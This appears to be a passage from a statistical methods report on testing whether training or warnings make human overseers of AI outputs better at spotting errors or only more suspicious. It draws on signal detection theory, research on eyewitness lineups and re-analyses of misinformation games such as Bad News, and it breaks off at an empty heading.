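Misinformation researchers often ask people to rate how accurate or reliable an item seems, then subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Many call this difference discernment. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the registered plan for a re-analysis of such studies, calls it the most popular outcome measure.

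Higham and colleagues object that a rating depends on how a person uses the scale as well as on how convincing the item seems. Higham began his career in Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%. After moving to Britain, he found that marking to the same standard gave marks that were too high, so he lowered them towards the local average of about 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not changed.

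Higham and colleagues modelled people rating news on a seven-point scale to show how their use of the scale affects difference scores. They kept true and false items one standard deviation apart, so d′ was always 1, and varied only how people used the scale.

| How people use the scale | Average for true items | Average for false items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings spread over the whole scale | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
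| More evidence of truth required for a high rating | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

The difference more than doubled with no change in discernment, while the area under the ROC curve varied by only 0.019.

An average rating on a scale that starts at 1 equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of items rated above each boundary, so the difference between two averages is the sum of H − F over all the boundaries. On a four-point scale, the baseline overseer's average is 2.75 for bad outputs and 1.75 for good ones. The difference is 1.00, and her three boundaries contribute 0.24, 0.40 and 0.36. If she changed every 3 to a 4 and every 2 to a 1, each boundary would contribute 0.40 and her score would rise to 1.20, even though she would accept and reject exactly the same outputs.

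Higham and colleagues found a real example of this mistake in data on *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against fake news. Players rated the reliability of seven false posts and two true ones before and after the game. Ratings fell for both kinds but more for the false posts, and the original researchers concluded that discernment had improved. In the re-analysis, which covered 1,216 people, the average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate measure of bias showed a clear shift towards judging posts unreliable. Each person's AUC is crude because there were only two true posts, but with so many people the 95% interval for the average change was narrow, from −0.01 to 0.02.

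### The case for difference scores

Guay and colleagues had recommended difference scores a few months before this critique appeared. They were mainly criticizing research that tests people only on false content. They proposed that researchers first compare the true-minus-false difference between the treated and control groups, usually through an interaction term in a regression, and then look at the effects on true and false items separately to see which produced the result. The interaction corresponds to b₃ in the mixed model, but is in units of ratings or percentage points instead of z-scores.

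Guay and colleagues acknowledge that this score reflects a value judgment that believing one false item is as bad as believing one true item is good. Researchers who disagree can weight the two differently, as long as they commit to the weights before the experiment.

This is a good defence of the score as a measure of consequences. If half of an employer's outputs are good and half are bad, and catching an error helps her as much as a needless rejection hurts her, then the lenient overseers whose score rose from 0.27 to 0.42 are more useful to her than before. But Higham and colleagues want to know whether people have become better at telling true from false, and these overseers have not.

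The defence works less well for ratings, because a point on a rating scale has no fixed value. Looking at true and false items separately does not solve the problem either. In the table above, people who switch from using the whole scale to giving mostly 1s and 7s raise their average rating for true items by 0.59 and lower it for false items by 0.59. Guay and colleagues would count that pattern as a success, even though here it comes entirely from how people use the scale. A criterion shift in accept-or-reject decisions cannot produce this pattern, because it must move the acceptance rates for true and false items in the same direction.

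A difference between rates is safe evidence of better discernment if hits rise and false alarms do not. Researchers who have ratings can calculate AUC from the same data.

### The appropriate reliance ratio

Studies of AI advice often ask whether people rely on it appropriately, meaning that they follow good advice and ignore bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, have participants answer a question, read a language model's advice and answer again. They analyse only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. Their appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is:

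ARR = share of good advice accepted ÷ share of bad advice accepted = (1 − F) ÷ (1 − H)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means that they follow good advice more often. Of the three interventions that Bo and colleagues tested, only a one-sentence disclaimer raised the ratio significantly, and it did so on only one of two tasks.

In the running example, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2.0 at baseline, 0.65 ÷ 0.24 = 2.7 after the warning, and 0.86 ÷ 0.32 = 2.7 after the training. It is therefore the same for an overseer who has learned something as for one who has only become more suspicious. If the warned overseer became even more suspicious, lowering her criterion until she rejected 95% of bad outputs, she would also reject 71% of good ones, and her ratio would rise to 5.8.

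The ratio rises because a suspicious overseer accepts only outputs that show almost no sign of a fault, and good outputs most outnumber bad ones in that group. But the warning lowers the ratio of hits to false alarms, H ÷ F, from 3.0 to 2.2. An analyst could therefore report that the same warning had helped or harmed, depending on which ratio she chose.

ARR is still useful for testing whether people have any discernment, because the ratio is 1 at every criterion when d′ is zero. A higher ratio in one group than in another is also good evidence of better discernment, as long as the group with the higher ratio accepted at least as much of the good advice.

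### The same fault in police lineups

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses relied on a similar ratio for decades, and it influenced police practice. In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several people known to be innocent, called fillers. Police traditionally showed all the photographs at once (a simultaneous lineup). In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one photograph at a time and decides on each before seeing the next.

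In a police lineup, a hit is identifying a guilty suspect and a false alarm is identifying an innocent one. *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures Using ROC Analysis* (Gronlund, Wixted and Mickes) traces the preference for sequential lineups to an experiment that Lindsay and Wells published in 1985. Compared with simultaneous lineups, sequential lineups reduced false identifications from 43% to 17%, and correct ones only from 58% to 50%. The diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (H ÷ F), was 2.94 for sequential lineups and 1.35 for simultaneous ones. By 2013, 30% of US law enforcement agencies had adopted sequential lineups as a replacement or as an option, according to a survey cited in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018).

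The ratio of correct to false identifications rises whenever witnesses become more reluctant to identify anyone. Mickes and colleagues (2014) imagine telling witnesses that false identifications are a known problem and that they should be wary of choosing. Correct and false identifications might then fall from 42% and 7% to 32% and 4%, which would raise the ratio from 6 to 8 even though the witnesses' memories were no better.

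Gronlund and colleagues make the same point with invented confidence ratings that add up to the 1985 totals for sequential lineups. Counting every identification gives 50 correct and 17 false, a ratio of 2.94. Leaving out guesses gives 46 correct and 14 false, a ratio of 3.3. Counting only the identifications made with the highest confidence gives 6 correct and 1 false, a ratio of 6.0. The ratio changes with the confidence required even though the witnesses are the same, so no single ratio can describe the procedure.

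Later experiments gave mixed results on the ratio. In one with 2,529 participants, two of 24 comparisons significantly favoured sequential lineups and three significantly favoured simultaneous ones. Researchers then used ROC analysis to compare which procedure had the higher curve instead of the higher ratio. Wixted and Mickes report that a National Research Council committee endorsed the method as an improvement. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that the ROC studies found simultaneous lineups either better or equally good. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, the curves favour simultaneous lineups both in a laboratory study and in a model fitted to police data.

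The ratio could not separate better memory from greater caution, though it may still have given the right answer in 1985. Gronlund and colleagues acknowledge that d′ also favours the sequential lineup in those data, and the formula for accept-or-reject decisions gives 0.95 for the sequential lineup against 0.38 for the simultaneous one.

ROC analysis did not end the argument. In a simulation in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, witnesses had equally good memories under both lineup procedures, but the curves still differed. A sequential lineup ends at the first identification, so witnesses who choose too readily often pick a filler before they see the guilty suspect. Wixted and Mickes reply that policymakers need to know how well a procedure sorts the guilty from the innocent in practice, and that AUC measures this regardless of what happens in memory. The complication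 with ROC curves arises for overseers who pick the best of several outputs, but not for those who accept or reject one output at a time.

Wixted and Mickes also explain that, under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of guilt before an identification by H ÷ F gives the odds afterwards. ARR works the same way for accepted outputs. If 5% of outputs are bad, the odds that an output is good are 19 to 1 before anyone checks it. They are 38 to 1 once the baseline overseer has accepted it, and about 51 to 1 once the warned overseer has. The warned overseer's acceptance is therefore stronger evidence that an output is good, but she accepts fewer good outputs.

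### Precision and false trust

Precision is the share of rejections that are correct. At a base rate of 5%, precision is 14% at baseline, 10% after the warning and 20% after the training. If half the outputs were bad, it would be 75%, 68% and 83%. Precision depends on the base rate and the criterion, and usually falls as overseers reject more. It is the right figure for planning work because it gives the proportion of rejected outputs that need to be redone.

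The rate of false trust, defined as the share of bad outputs that overseers accept, is 1 − H. It falls from 40% to 24% after the warning but, like the hit rate, does not count false alarms.

The following table gives the value of each measure in the running example, with accuracy and precision at a base rate of 5%.

| Measure | Formula | Baseline | Warning | Training | Safe as evidence of discernment when |
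|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | H | 60% | 76% | 68% | false alarms have not risen |
| False trust | 1 − H | 40% | 24% | 32% | false alarms have not risen |
| Accuracy | p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F) | 79% | 66% | 85% | hits have not fallen and false alarms have not risen |
| Difference between rates | H − F | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 | hits have not fallen and false alarms have not risen |
| Difference between average ratings | sum of H − F over all boundaries | 1.00 | no ratings | no ratings | AUC from the same ratings agrees |
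| Appropriate reliance ratio | (1 − F) ÷ (1 − H) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | acceptance of good outputs has not fallen |
| Diagnosticity ratio | H ÷ F | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | hits have not fallen |
| Precision | p × H ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × F) | 14% | 10% | 20% | hits have not fallen and the base rate is the same |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.55 | the two humps are about equally wide |
| AUC | area under the ROC curve | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | ratings are available to trace the curve |

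## Designing a trial that separates the two

To test the training course from the running example, an employer could randomly assign some overseers to take it, have everyone judge AI outputs, and compare d′ and c between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in ability and caution. It doesn't correct for poorly chosen outputs, different instructions for each group, or a trial that is too small.

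### Choosing the outputs

Before the trial starts, researchers have to establish which outputs are good and which are bad, by a standard that does not depend on the overseers. Sometimes they can use what happened later. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, radiologists rated scans for signs of cancer, and the correct answer was whether the patient had cancer within two years. Otherwise experts must decide. If the experts disagree about an output, researchers can drop it, but dropping many leaves only clear cases, which are easier to judge than the outputs overseers see at work.

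Good and bad outputs should also match in topic, length and polish. If the bad ones tend to be shorter, an overseer who rejects short answers without reading them will get a positive d′, and a course that happens to make people distrust short answers will seem to work. This advantage will disappear once a model writes long wrong answers. However, if short answers are also worse in daily use, matching on length removes a cue that overseers could sensibly rely on. The researcher should check whether they are before deciding what to match.

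Planting errors is the surest way to match correct and faulty outputs. For each of their 19 restaurant requests, Chen and colleagues prepared one recommendation that met every requirement and one that broke exactly one, keeping the request, candidate restaurants and customer reviews the same. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A review exposing the fault was always on screen, so the near-perfect hit rates do not show how the overseers, which were language models, would handle less obvious errors. Chen and colleagues also checked the stated reason for each rejection. In 98% of hits, the overseer named the requirement that was actually broken. Asking human overseers for their reasons would likewise show how many of their hits were lucky.

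Real errors are closer than planted ones to what overseers face. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a reasoning model's right and wrong answers to problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. But a model fails more often on hard problems, so its wrong answers may come from harder questions than its right ones. Selected real outputs can also be unrepresentative. The AI system in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues was right on 36% of the moves they used, compared with 53% in the full set of recordings. For the main test, the better choice is real errors matched as closely as possible with good outputs. Planted errors can cover faults that are dangerous but too rare to collect.

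The number of different outputs limits how much a trial can show, no matter how many people take part. Suppose a course's effect on the z-score of rejection varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the estimated change in d′ (the typical size of its chance error) would then be at least 0.22 with 10 bad and 10 good outputs, and at least 0.07 with 100 of each.

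The best approach is therefore to give each overseer a random selection from a large pool of tasks. Palod and colleagues had each participant judge four answers that everyone saw and four drawn at random from the wider set. The shared answers allow a direct comparison between groups, and the random ones make the result less likely to depend on a few hand-picked problems. Chen and colleagues, who had only 19 tasks, repeated their main analysis 19 times, leaving out a different task each time. The estimated effect hardly changed, so no single task had produced it. That check can't show whether the effect would appear on other kinds of tasks.

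### How many outputs should be bad

An even split between good and bad outputs measures d′ about as precisely as a given number of judgments allows. At the running example's baseline, 100 bad and 100 good outputs give d′ a standard error of 0.19. If 10 of the 200 outputs (5%) were bad, as might happen in daily use, the standard error would be 0.41. At that rate, the trial would need about 940 judgments to match the precision of the even split.

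Palod and colleagues give another reason for an even split. If the AI system is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well, and every kind of help looks effective.

The disadvantage of an even split is that overseers may behave differently when faults are common. Their criterion depends on how many faults they expect, so measuring it on an even split will not show how readily they would reject outputs at work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise a related objection. Experiments that assign an AI adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time have equal statistical power on right and wrong answers, but they cannot show whether people defer too much to a system they have good reason to trust. Recchia and colleagues therefore used questions on which the model was right three times out of four.

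Their choice meant that each participant, who saw four questions, saw only one wrong answer, so a person's hit rate could only be 0% or 100%. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant received two flawed responses and only one sound one, so a person's false-alarm rate had the same limitation. Such data can support estimates for a group but provide very little information about any one person.

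A trial can have overseers first judge an even mix of good and bad outputs, as the main test of d′, and then a longer series with a realistic share of bad outputs, to show where they set the criterion when bad outputs are rare. The researcher should not tell them the exact number of bad outputs in a short series, because someone who knows that four out of eight are bad, and has already rejected four, may accept the rest without reading them.

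### What overseers know and what they earn

Overseers need some idea of how reliable the AI system is, and what they are told about it can shift their criterion. Radiologists have long faced this problem because they often test themselves on sets of scans with far more disease than a clinic would see. Researchers differ in what they tell the readers, the radiologists who judge the scans. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* considers it good design to keep readers from knowing how common abnormalities are. The readers in the lung cancer study knew that the set contained extra cancers but not how many. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where 129 lesions were malignant and 129 benign, the researchers told readers that the split was about even so that readers would not apply a threshold suited to a clinic.

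Any of these policies can work in a comparison as long as both groups hear the same thing. An intervention that includes information about reliability can break this condition. If a course opens by telling people that the system is wrong 30% of the time, it warns them as well as training them, and its effect on the criterion may come entirely from that sentence. Giving the untrained group the same sentence solves this. Both groups should also get the same feedback during the test, or none, because feedback also teaches people how common errors are.

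Pay needs the same care because it can change how readily participants reject outputs. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave participants a reason to engage with the material but no reason to favour acceptance or rejection. If one group instead earned twice as much for catching an error as for accepting a good output, its members would have a reason to reject more. When half the outputs are bad, an overseer with a d′ of 1.09 earns most under equal pay with a criterion of zero, where she rejects 71% of bad outputs and 29% of good ones. Under the unequal pay, her best criterion is −0.63, where she rejects 88% of bad outputs and 53% of good ones, although she is no better at telling them apart.

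Incentives may also affect sensitivity, because people with more to gain may check more thoroughly. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced overreliance. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on their answers. But this was a weak test of paying for correct decisions, because the bonus didn't depend on the participant's own accuracy. It depended on whether the language model they had talked to became more accurate when it imitated their questioning.

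### Comparison groups

A group that receives no intervention shows what overseers would have done anyway. It also reveals practice effects, which would look like effects of the course in a trial that only compared the same people before and after it.

A further group should receive a short instruction to be more careful, such as "reject any output you have doubts about". This should move the criterion without changing d′, like the warning in the running example. If d′ changes anyway, people may have read more carefully, or the two humps may differ in width. Time spent per output and confidence ratings help distinguish these explanations.

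The careful group also allows a comparison that needs no assumption about the humps. If its members reject as many good outputs as the trained overseers do but catch fewer bad ones, the trained overseers have better discernment. A trial of a long course would also benefit from a group that takes an equally long course without the relevant content, because even bogus training appeared to raise d′ in the lie-detection data that Zloteanu and Vuorre analysed.

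The trial also needs baselines that require no extra participants. One is the score an overseer would get by accepting every AI output, which equals the accuracy of the AI system alone. Many studies leave this baseline out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies judge success only by whether a person working with AI does better than the person alone.

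A team can pass that test just by deferring to the AI system. *Beyond AI advice* includes data from a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. Suppose people could not tell good advice from bad and followed a random share of the advice that contradicted their first answer. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, they would be right 63% of the time when they followed a third of that advice, 80% when they followed four fifths, and 87% when they followed all of it. Their accuracy would rise by up to 36 percentage points while d′ stayed at zero.

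Recchia and colleagues included this baseline in their experiment. They had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then after talking to a language model. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so the participants would have done better by copying its answers.

The participants may still have had some discernment. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong, a hit rate of 38%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of about 0.6. But in 20 of those 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participants may not have had to detect an error. Comparing a team's accuracy with that of the AI alone therefore tests whether oversight improves the final decisions,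 and a team can fail that test even if its members have some ability to spot errors.

A team can also beat both the person and the AI system without judging the system's outputs well. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult a model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they went beyond one turn of conversation. They suggest that part of the success came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. This strategy stops helping when the system knows everything that the overseer knows. To allow for this, Palod and colleagues asked participants, before showing them the AI's answer, whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. Analysts can then look separately at the problems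 that participants said they could not solve.

If the intervention is an AI system, such as a model that writes critiques, its own verdicts are another baseline. Overseers whose d′ is no higher than the model's may just be repeating its verdicts.

### What to record

At a minimum, the trial has to record whether participants accept or reject each output. If they also rate their confidence, the analyst can draw an ROC curve. Poelitz and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI system had picked the right piece. Participants also chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the system to explain, or give it a clearer instruction. With options like these, the researcher has to state before the trial which ones count as a rejection. Otherwise, the researcher could pick the definition afterwards that makes the intervention look best.

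Testing overseers both before and after the intervention, on different outputs each time, lets the analyst compare each person's two results, which removes much of the variation between people. Half of the overseers should judge batch A first and the other half batch B first, in case one batch is easier.

Recchia and colleagues asked for a judgment on the same question before and after each conversation. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, people who had answered first adopted correct advice against their own view only 34% of the time. In such disagreements, a second person who had not seen the advice sided with the correct AI answer 71% of the time. If overseers at work will see the AI's output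 straight away, a trial that has them answer before seeing it tests them on a different task.

If researchers can switch an aid on and off, every overseer can work both with and without it. In the lung cancer study, each reader judged half the scans with AI help and half without, then waited a month and judged the same scans with the conditions swapped. The wait made readers less likely to remember a scan. This design does not work for training, because training cannot be undone.

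Finally, overseers should take another test some weeks later to show whether the benefit lasts. This test should use outputs they have not seen, including some with kinds of error that the course did not cover, to show whether they learned something general or only remember the course's examples.

### How many judgments the trial needs

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give the usual formula for the standard error of d′, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

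SE² = H(1 − H) ÷ (B × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (G × φ(z(F))²)

B and G are the numbers of judgments on bad and good outputs, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given z-score (dnorm in R). At the running example's baseline, with 100 judgments of each kind, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.020. They sum to 0.036, and the square root of that is 0.19. The 95% interval for a d′ of 1.09 therefore runs from about 0.72 to 1.47.

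The formula is an approximation. Suero and colleagues found in simulations that it can greatly overstate the uncertainty, and they recommend Miller's exact method instead. In *The sampling distribution of d'* (1996), Miller found the approximation excellent with more than 100 trials of each kind and a d′ of up to about 1.

The squared standard error of a difference between two groups is the sum of the groups' squared standard errors. The training raised d′ by 0.45, and with 100 judgments of each kind per group, the standard error of that gain is 0.28. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 1.00, so a trial of this size could not rule out that the training had no effect. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition, each judging four right and four wrong answers, which also gives 100 judgments of each kind per condition. At the running example's rates, a trial of that size would have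 slightly more than a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true gain were 0.45.

Researchers usually aim for a chance of 80%, which requires the following number of judgments of each kind in each group:

n = 7.85 × 2 × 3.65 ÷ (gain in d′)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 is the z-value for 80% power. The 3.65 is the baseline SE² for one judgment of each kind.

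| True gain in d′ | Judgments on bad outputs per group (and as many on good ones) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | about 280 |
| 0.30 | about 640 |
| 0.20 | about 1,430 |
| 0.10 | about 5,730 |

These figures use the baseline's standard error for both groups. With the trained group's slightly larger one, a gain of 0.45 needs about 300.

They also treat every judgment as independent, as if overseers did not differ in ability. If each overseer judges 20 bad and 20 good outputs, 280 of each would take 14 overseers per group. But if overseers' true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the trial needs about 34 per group. Adding overseers helps more than giving the same ones more to judge, because extra judgments from one person do not show how other people differ. Variation between outputs raises the number further. The practical way to choose a sample size is to simulate the trial many times, each time generating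 data with a plausible gain and plausible variation among people and outputs, fitting the mixed model, and checking whether the model detects the gain.

Each person still has to make enough judgments. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each person answered four questions, and some of the planned models with participant and question effects failed to converge or gave unreliable fits. Estimating a usable d′ for each person requires many more judgments. Miller recommends at least 60 outputs of each kind for a d′ of up to 2, and 100 to 200 for a d′ between 2 and 3.

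All groups should judge equal numbers of outputs. Small samples bias d′ by an amount that depends on the number of trials. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had the same true d′ of 2.56, but half the participants had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

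### When d′ does not change

A significant change in c and a nonsignificant change in d′ do not show that an intervention moved only the criterion, because the trial may have been too small to detect a change in d′. In the running example, the warning changed d′ by 0.00. With 100 judgments of each kind, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with a gain as large as the one from training.

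Poelitz and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion when they call participants who saw well-targeted expressions of doubt "indistinguishable" from participants who could see the puzzle board, because no measure of decision quality differed significantly. The gap between average ratings of correct and wrong moves differed by only 1.1 points between the groups. But in another comparison in the same study, the 95% interval extended about 8 points on either side of the estimate. If the uncertainty was similar here, a difference of several points in either direction remains possible.

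An equivalence test is a way to check whether a change is too small to matter. Before the trial, the researcher chooses the largest change in d′ that would be negligible, for example 0.2 in either direction. At the baseline criterion, a gain of 0.2 would mean about four more errors caught per 100 bad outputs and three fewer false alarms per 100 good ones. After the trial, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change, which corresponds to testing each limit at the 5% level. If the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the change is negligible by that standard. The interval for the warning is −0.44 to 0.44, which is too wide to show whether the change is negligible. Settling that would take about 1,500 judgments of good outputs and 1,500 of bad ones in each group, before allowing for clustering.

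*Beyond AI advice* uses a Bayesian version of this idea. It compares ordinary AI advice with an arrangement where a person and an AI system answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The researchers treated accuracy differences of up to one percentage point as practically zero. Across all ten datasets, the independent arrangement was 4.45 points more accurate, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27, far outside that range. When the advice came with explanations, they could conclude that the two methods performed similarly in two of 16 comparisons.

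A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no change means the results were five times as probable if d′ stayed the same as if it changed. To calculate the factor, the researcher has to specify what sizes of change would be likely if d′ did change. If typical changes are assumed to be around 0.45, the warning data give a factor of about 2 in favour of no change, which is weak evidence. If they are assumed to be around 2, the same data give a factor of about 7.5, because the observed change was much smaller than that. A researcher can therefore make "no change" look well supported by comparing it with an implausible alternative. An equivalence test is easier for a reader to check, because anyone can judge whether the chosen margin is small enough.

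### A checklist for reading a study

1. **Do both rates appear for every group?** Look for the share of bad outputs rejected and the share of good outputs rejected, and check which one the paper calls a hit. With both, a reader can calculate d′ and c. If both rates rose, look for an ROC curve as well.
2. **Where did the outputs come from?** The paper should explain who decided which were bad, whether the errors were real or planted, and how the researchers selected them. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of radiology studies, found that only 18 of the 34 that applied extra selection criteria to their cases stated how.
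3. **Could overseers have used a shortcut?** Compare the good and bad outputs for length, topic and difficulty.
4. **Did anything besides the intervention differ between groups?** Check the share of bad outputs, what overseers heard about the AI's reliability, their pay, their time and the number of outputs they judged.
5. **How would someone who accepts everything have scored?** If the paper reports accuracy, compare it with the AI system's own.
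6. **Would a plain instruction to be careful have done the same?** Without such a group, the case for better discernment rests on d′ or AUC alone.
7. **How many people and how many different outputs were there?** The radiology review found a median of six readers per study. The analysis should allow for variation among both people and outputs. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, warns that its own intervals are probably too narrow because none of the studies it combined had published the data needed to do this.
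8. **How uncertain is the change in d′?** If the paper gives only group totals, the formula above provides a lower limit in most cases. If it gives the mean and variance of people's hit and false-alarm rates, Botella and Suero (2019) describe how to estimate the variance of d′ from them.
9. **Does a claim of "no effect on discernment" come with an interval?** Check whether the interval excludes every change large enough to matter.
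10. **Did the researchers commit to their main measure in advance?** With hits, accuracy, ratios and d′ all available, one of them may well favour the intervention by chance.
11. **Did the benefit last, and did it extend to new outputs?** A test straight after training, on examples like those in the course, shows neither.

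## What misinformation studies found

Psychologists have tested whether games, videos and lists of tips help people recognize false news, and they have argued at length over whether these interventions improve discernment or only make people more skeptical. In these studies, the reader of a headline corresponds to the overseer, and the headline to the AI output. In this report, a hit means judging a false item false, and a false alarm means judging a true item false. Many of the studies instead treat true news as the signal, so a hit means judging a true item true and a false alarm means judging a false item true.

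### Inoculation and the games built on it

Most of the argument concerns inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He thought that people who met a weak version of an argument, along with its rebuttal, would resist stronger versions later. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts that an intervention needs to count as inoculation. It warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. It also shows them weakened examples of the manipulation and explains how to recognize and refute it, which should make them able to resist. In the running example, the warning resembles the first part and the training course resembles the second, so inoculation could plausibly change the criterion,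 sensitivity or both.

*Bad News*, which people have played more than a million times, teaches players about manipulation techniques rather than particular false claims. The player is a fake news producer who must gain followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, she impersonates people, trolls, uses emotional language, polarizes groups, spreads conspiracy theories and discredits opponents. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

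The games' developers tested them by asking people to rate news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. People trusted false items less afterwards, and the developers concluded that the games help people spot misinformation. But one paper did not report its ratings of true items, and another left them out of its main analysis.

### The re-analysis of five studies

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied ROC analysis to the data from five of the developers' papers. They calculated each person's AUC before and after the game, and measured bias with an index that works as follows when H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

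bias = (H × F − (1 − H) × (1 − F)) ÷ (H × F + (1 − H) × (1 − F))

The index runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything. In the running example, the warning would raise it from −0.45 to 0.26, and the training would lower it only slightly, to about −0.49. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the index at each boundary of the rating scale and averaged the results.

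| Test | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, famous true stories | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, obscure true stories | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, item set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, item set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, follow-ups to 13 weeks | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
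| *Bad News*, follow-up at 9 weeks | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, survey inside the game | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, randomized experiment | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In seven of the eight tests, all but Set B, people became significantly more inclined to judge items false, whether or not the items were false. AUC rose much less consistently. In the last row, AUC did not change immediately after the game. It rose only at a follow-up a week later, which used different and easier items, and people who had played Tetris also improved at that follow-up.

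Several of the papers included control groups that played Tetris or did nothing. Averaged across the tests, AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, and the difference of 0.08 was not significant. Bias rose by 0.57 standard deviations with the games and by 0.16 without them, a significant difference. (These standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, so the figures are not in units of d′.)

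The evidence that the games made people more skeptical is stronger than the evidence that they did not improve discernment. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in AUC gains, which includes both no effect and a gain large enough to matter.

The effect on bias did not always last. In one experiment, people who had played *Bad News* were no longer significantly more skeptical nine weeks later. In another, the effect lasted 13 weeks, but those participants were tested several times in between, which may have sustained it.

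### Why the true items matter

The largest test is the only one in which discernment clearly improved right after *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test's two true items, which were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's departure from the European Union. Nearly everyone had heard of both, and their average rating before the game was 6.10 out of 7. The researchers who ran the test had invented the three false items, so nobody could be certain about them, and their average rating before the game was 2.61.

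A person who knows that Brexit is real will not start doubting it because of a game. If the game made people doubt everything they were unsure of, their ratings would fall for the invented stories but not for the famous true ones, and AUC would rise even though they had learned nothing about telling true from false.

Another experiment used true items that were as obscure as the false ones. One true item, for example, said that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. People gave true items the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the largest test. After the game, their bias clearly increased, but the 0.02 increase in AUC was not significant.

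The two item sets in the table also fit this account. Before the game, people rated true items 1.77 points higher than false ones in set A and 2.48 points higher in set B. *Bad News* made people more skeptical only about set A, where they had been less certain.

The explanation is plausible but not established. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham proposed it after seeing the results, and they did not preregister their analysis. In set A, where people were less certain, AUC rose by 0.03, as it did in the largest test. The rise in set A was not significant, but that test had far fewer participants. Obscure true items therefore made a gain harder to detect in these data, but this does not mean there was no gain.

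Another weakness is that some tests had 18 false items and only three true ones. People who noticed this would have had good reason to reject items more readily in the second test, whatever they had learned from the game. The mix cannot explain the whole effect, because Tetris players saw the same mix and their bias rose less, and the *Go Viral!* tests used equal numbers of true and false items.

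### Two ways to become more skeptical

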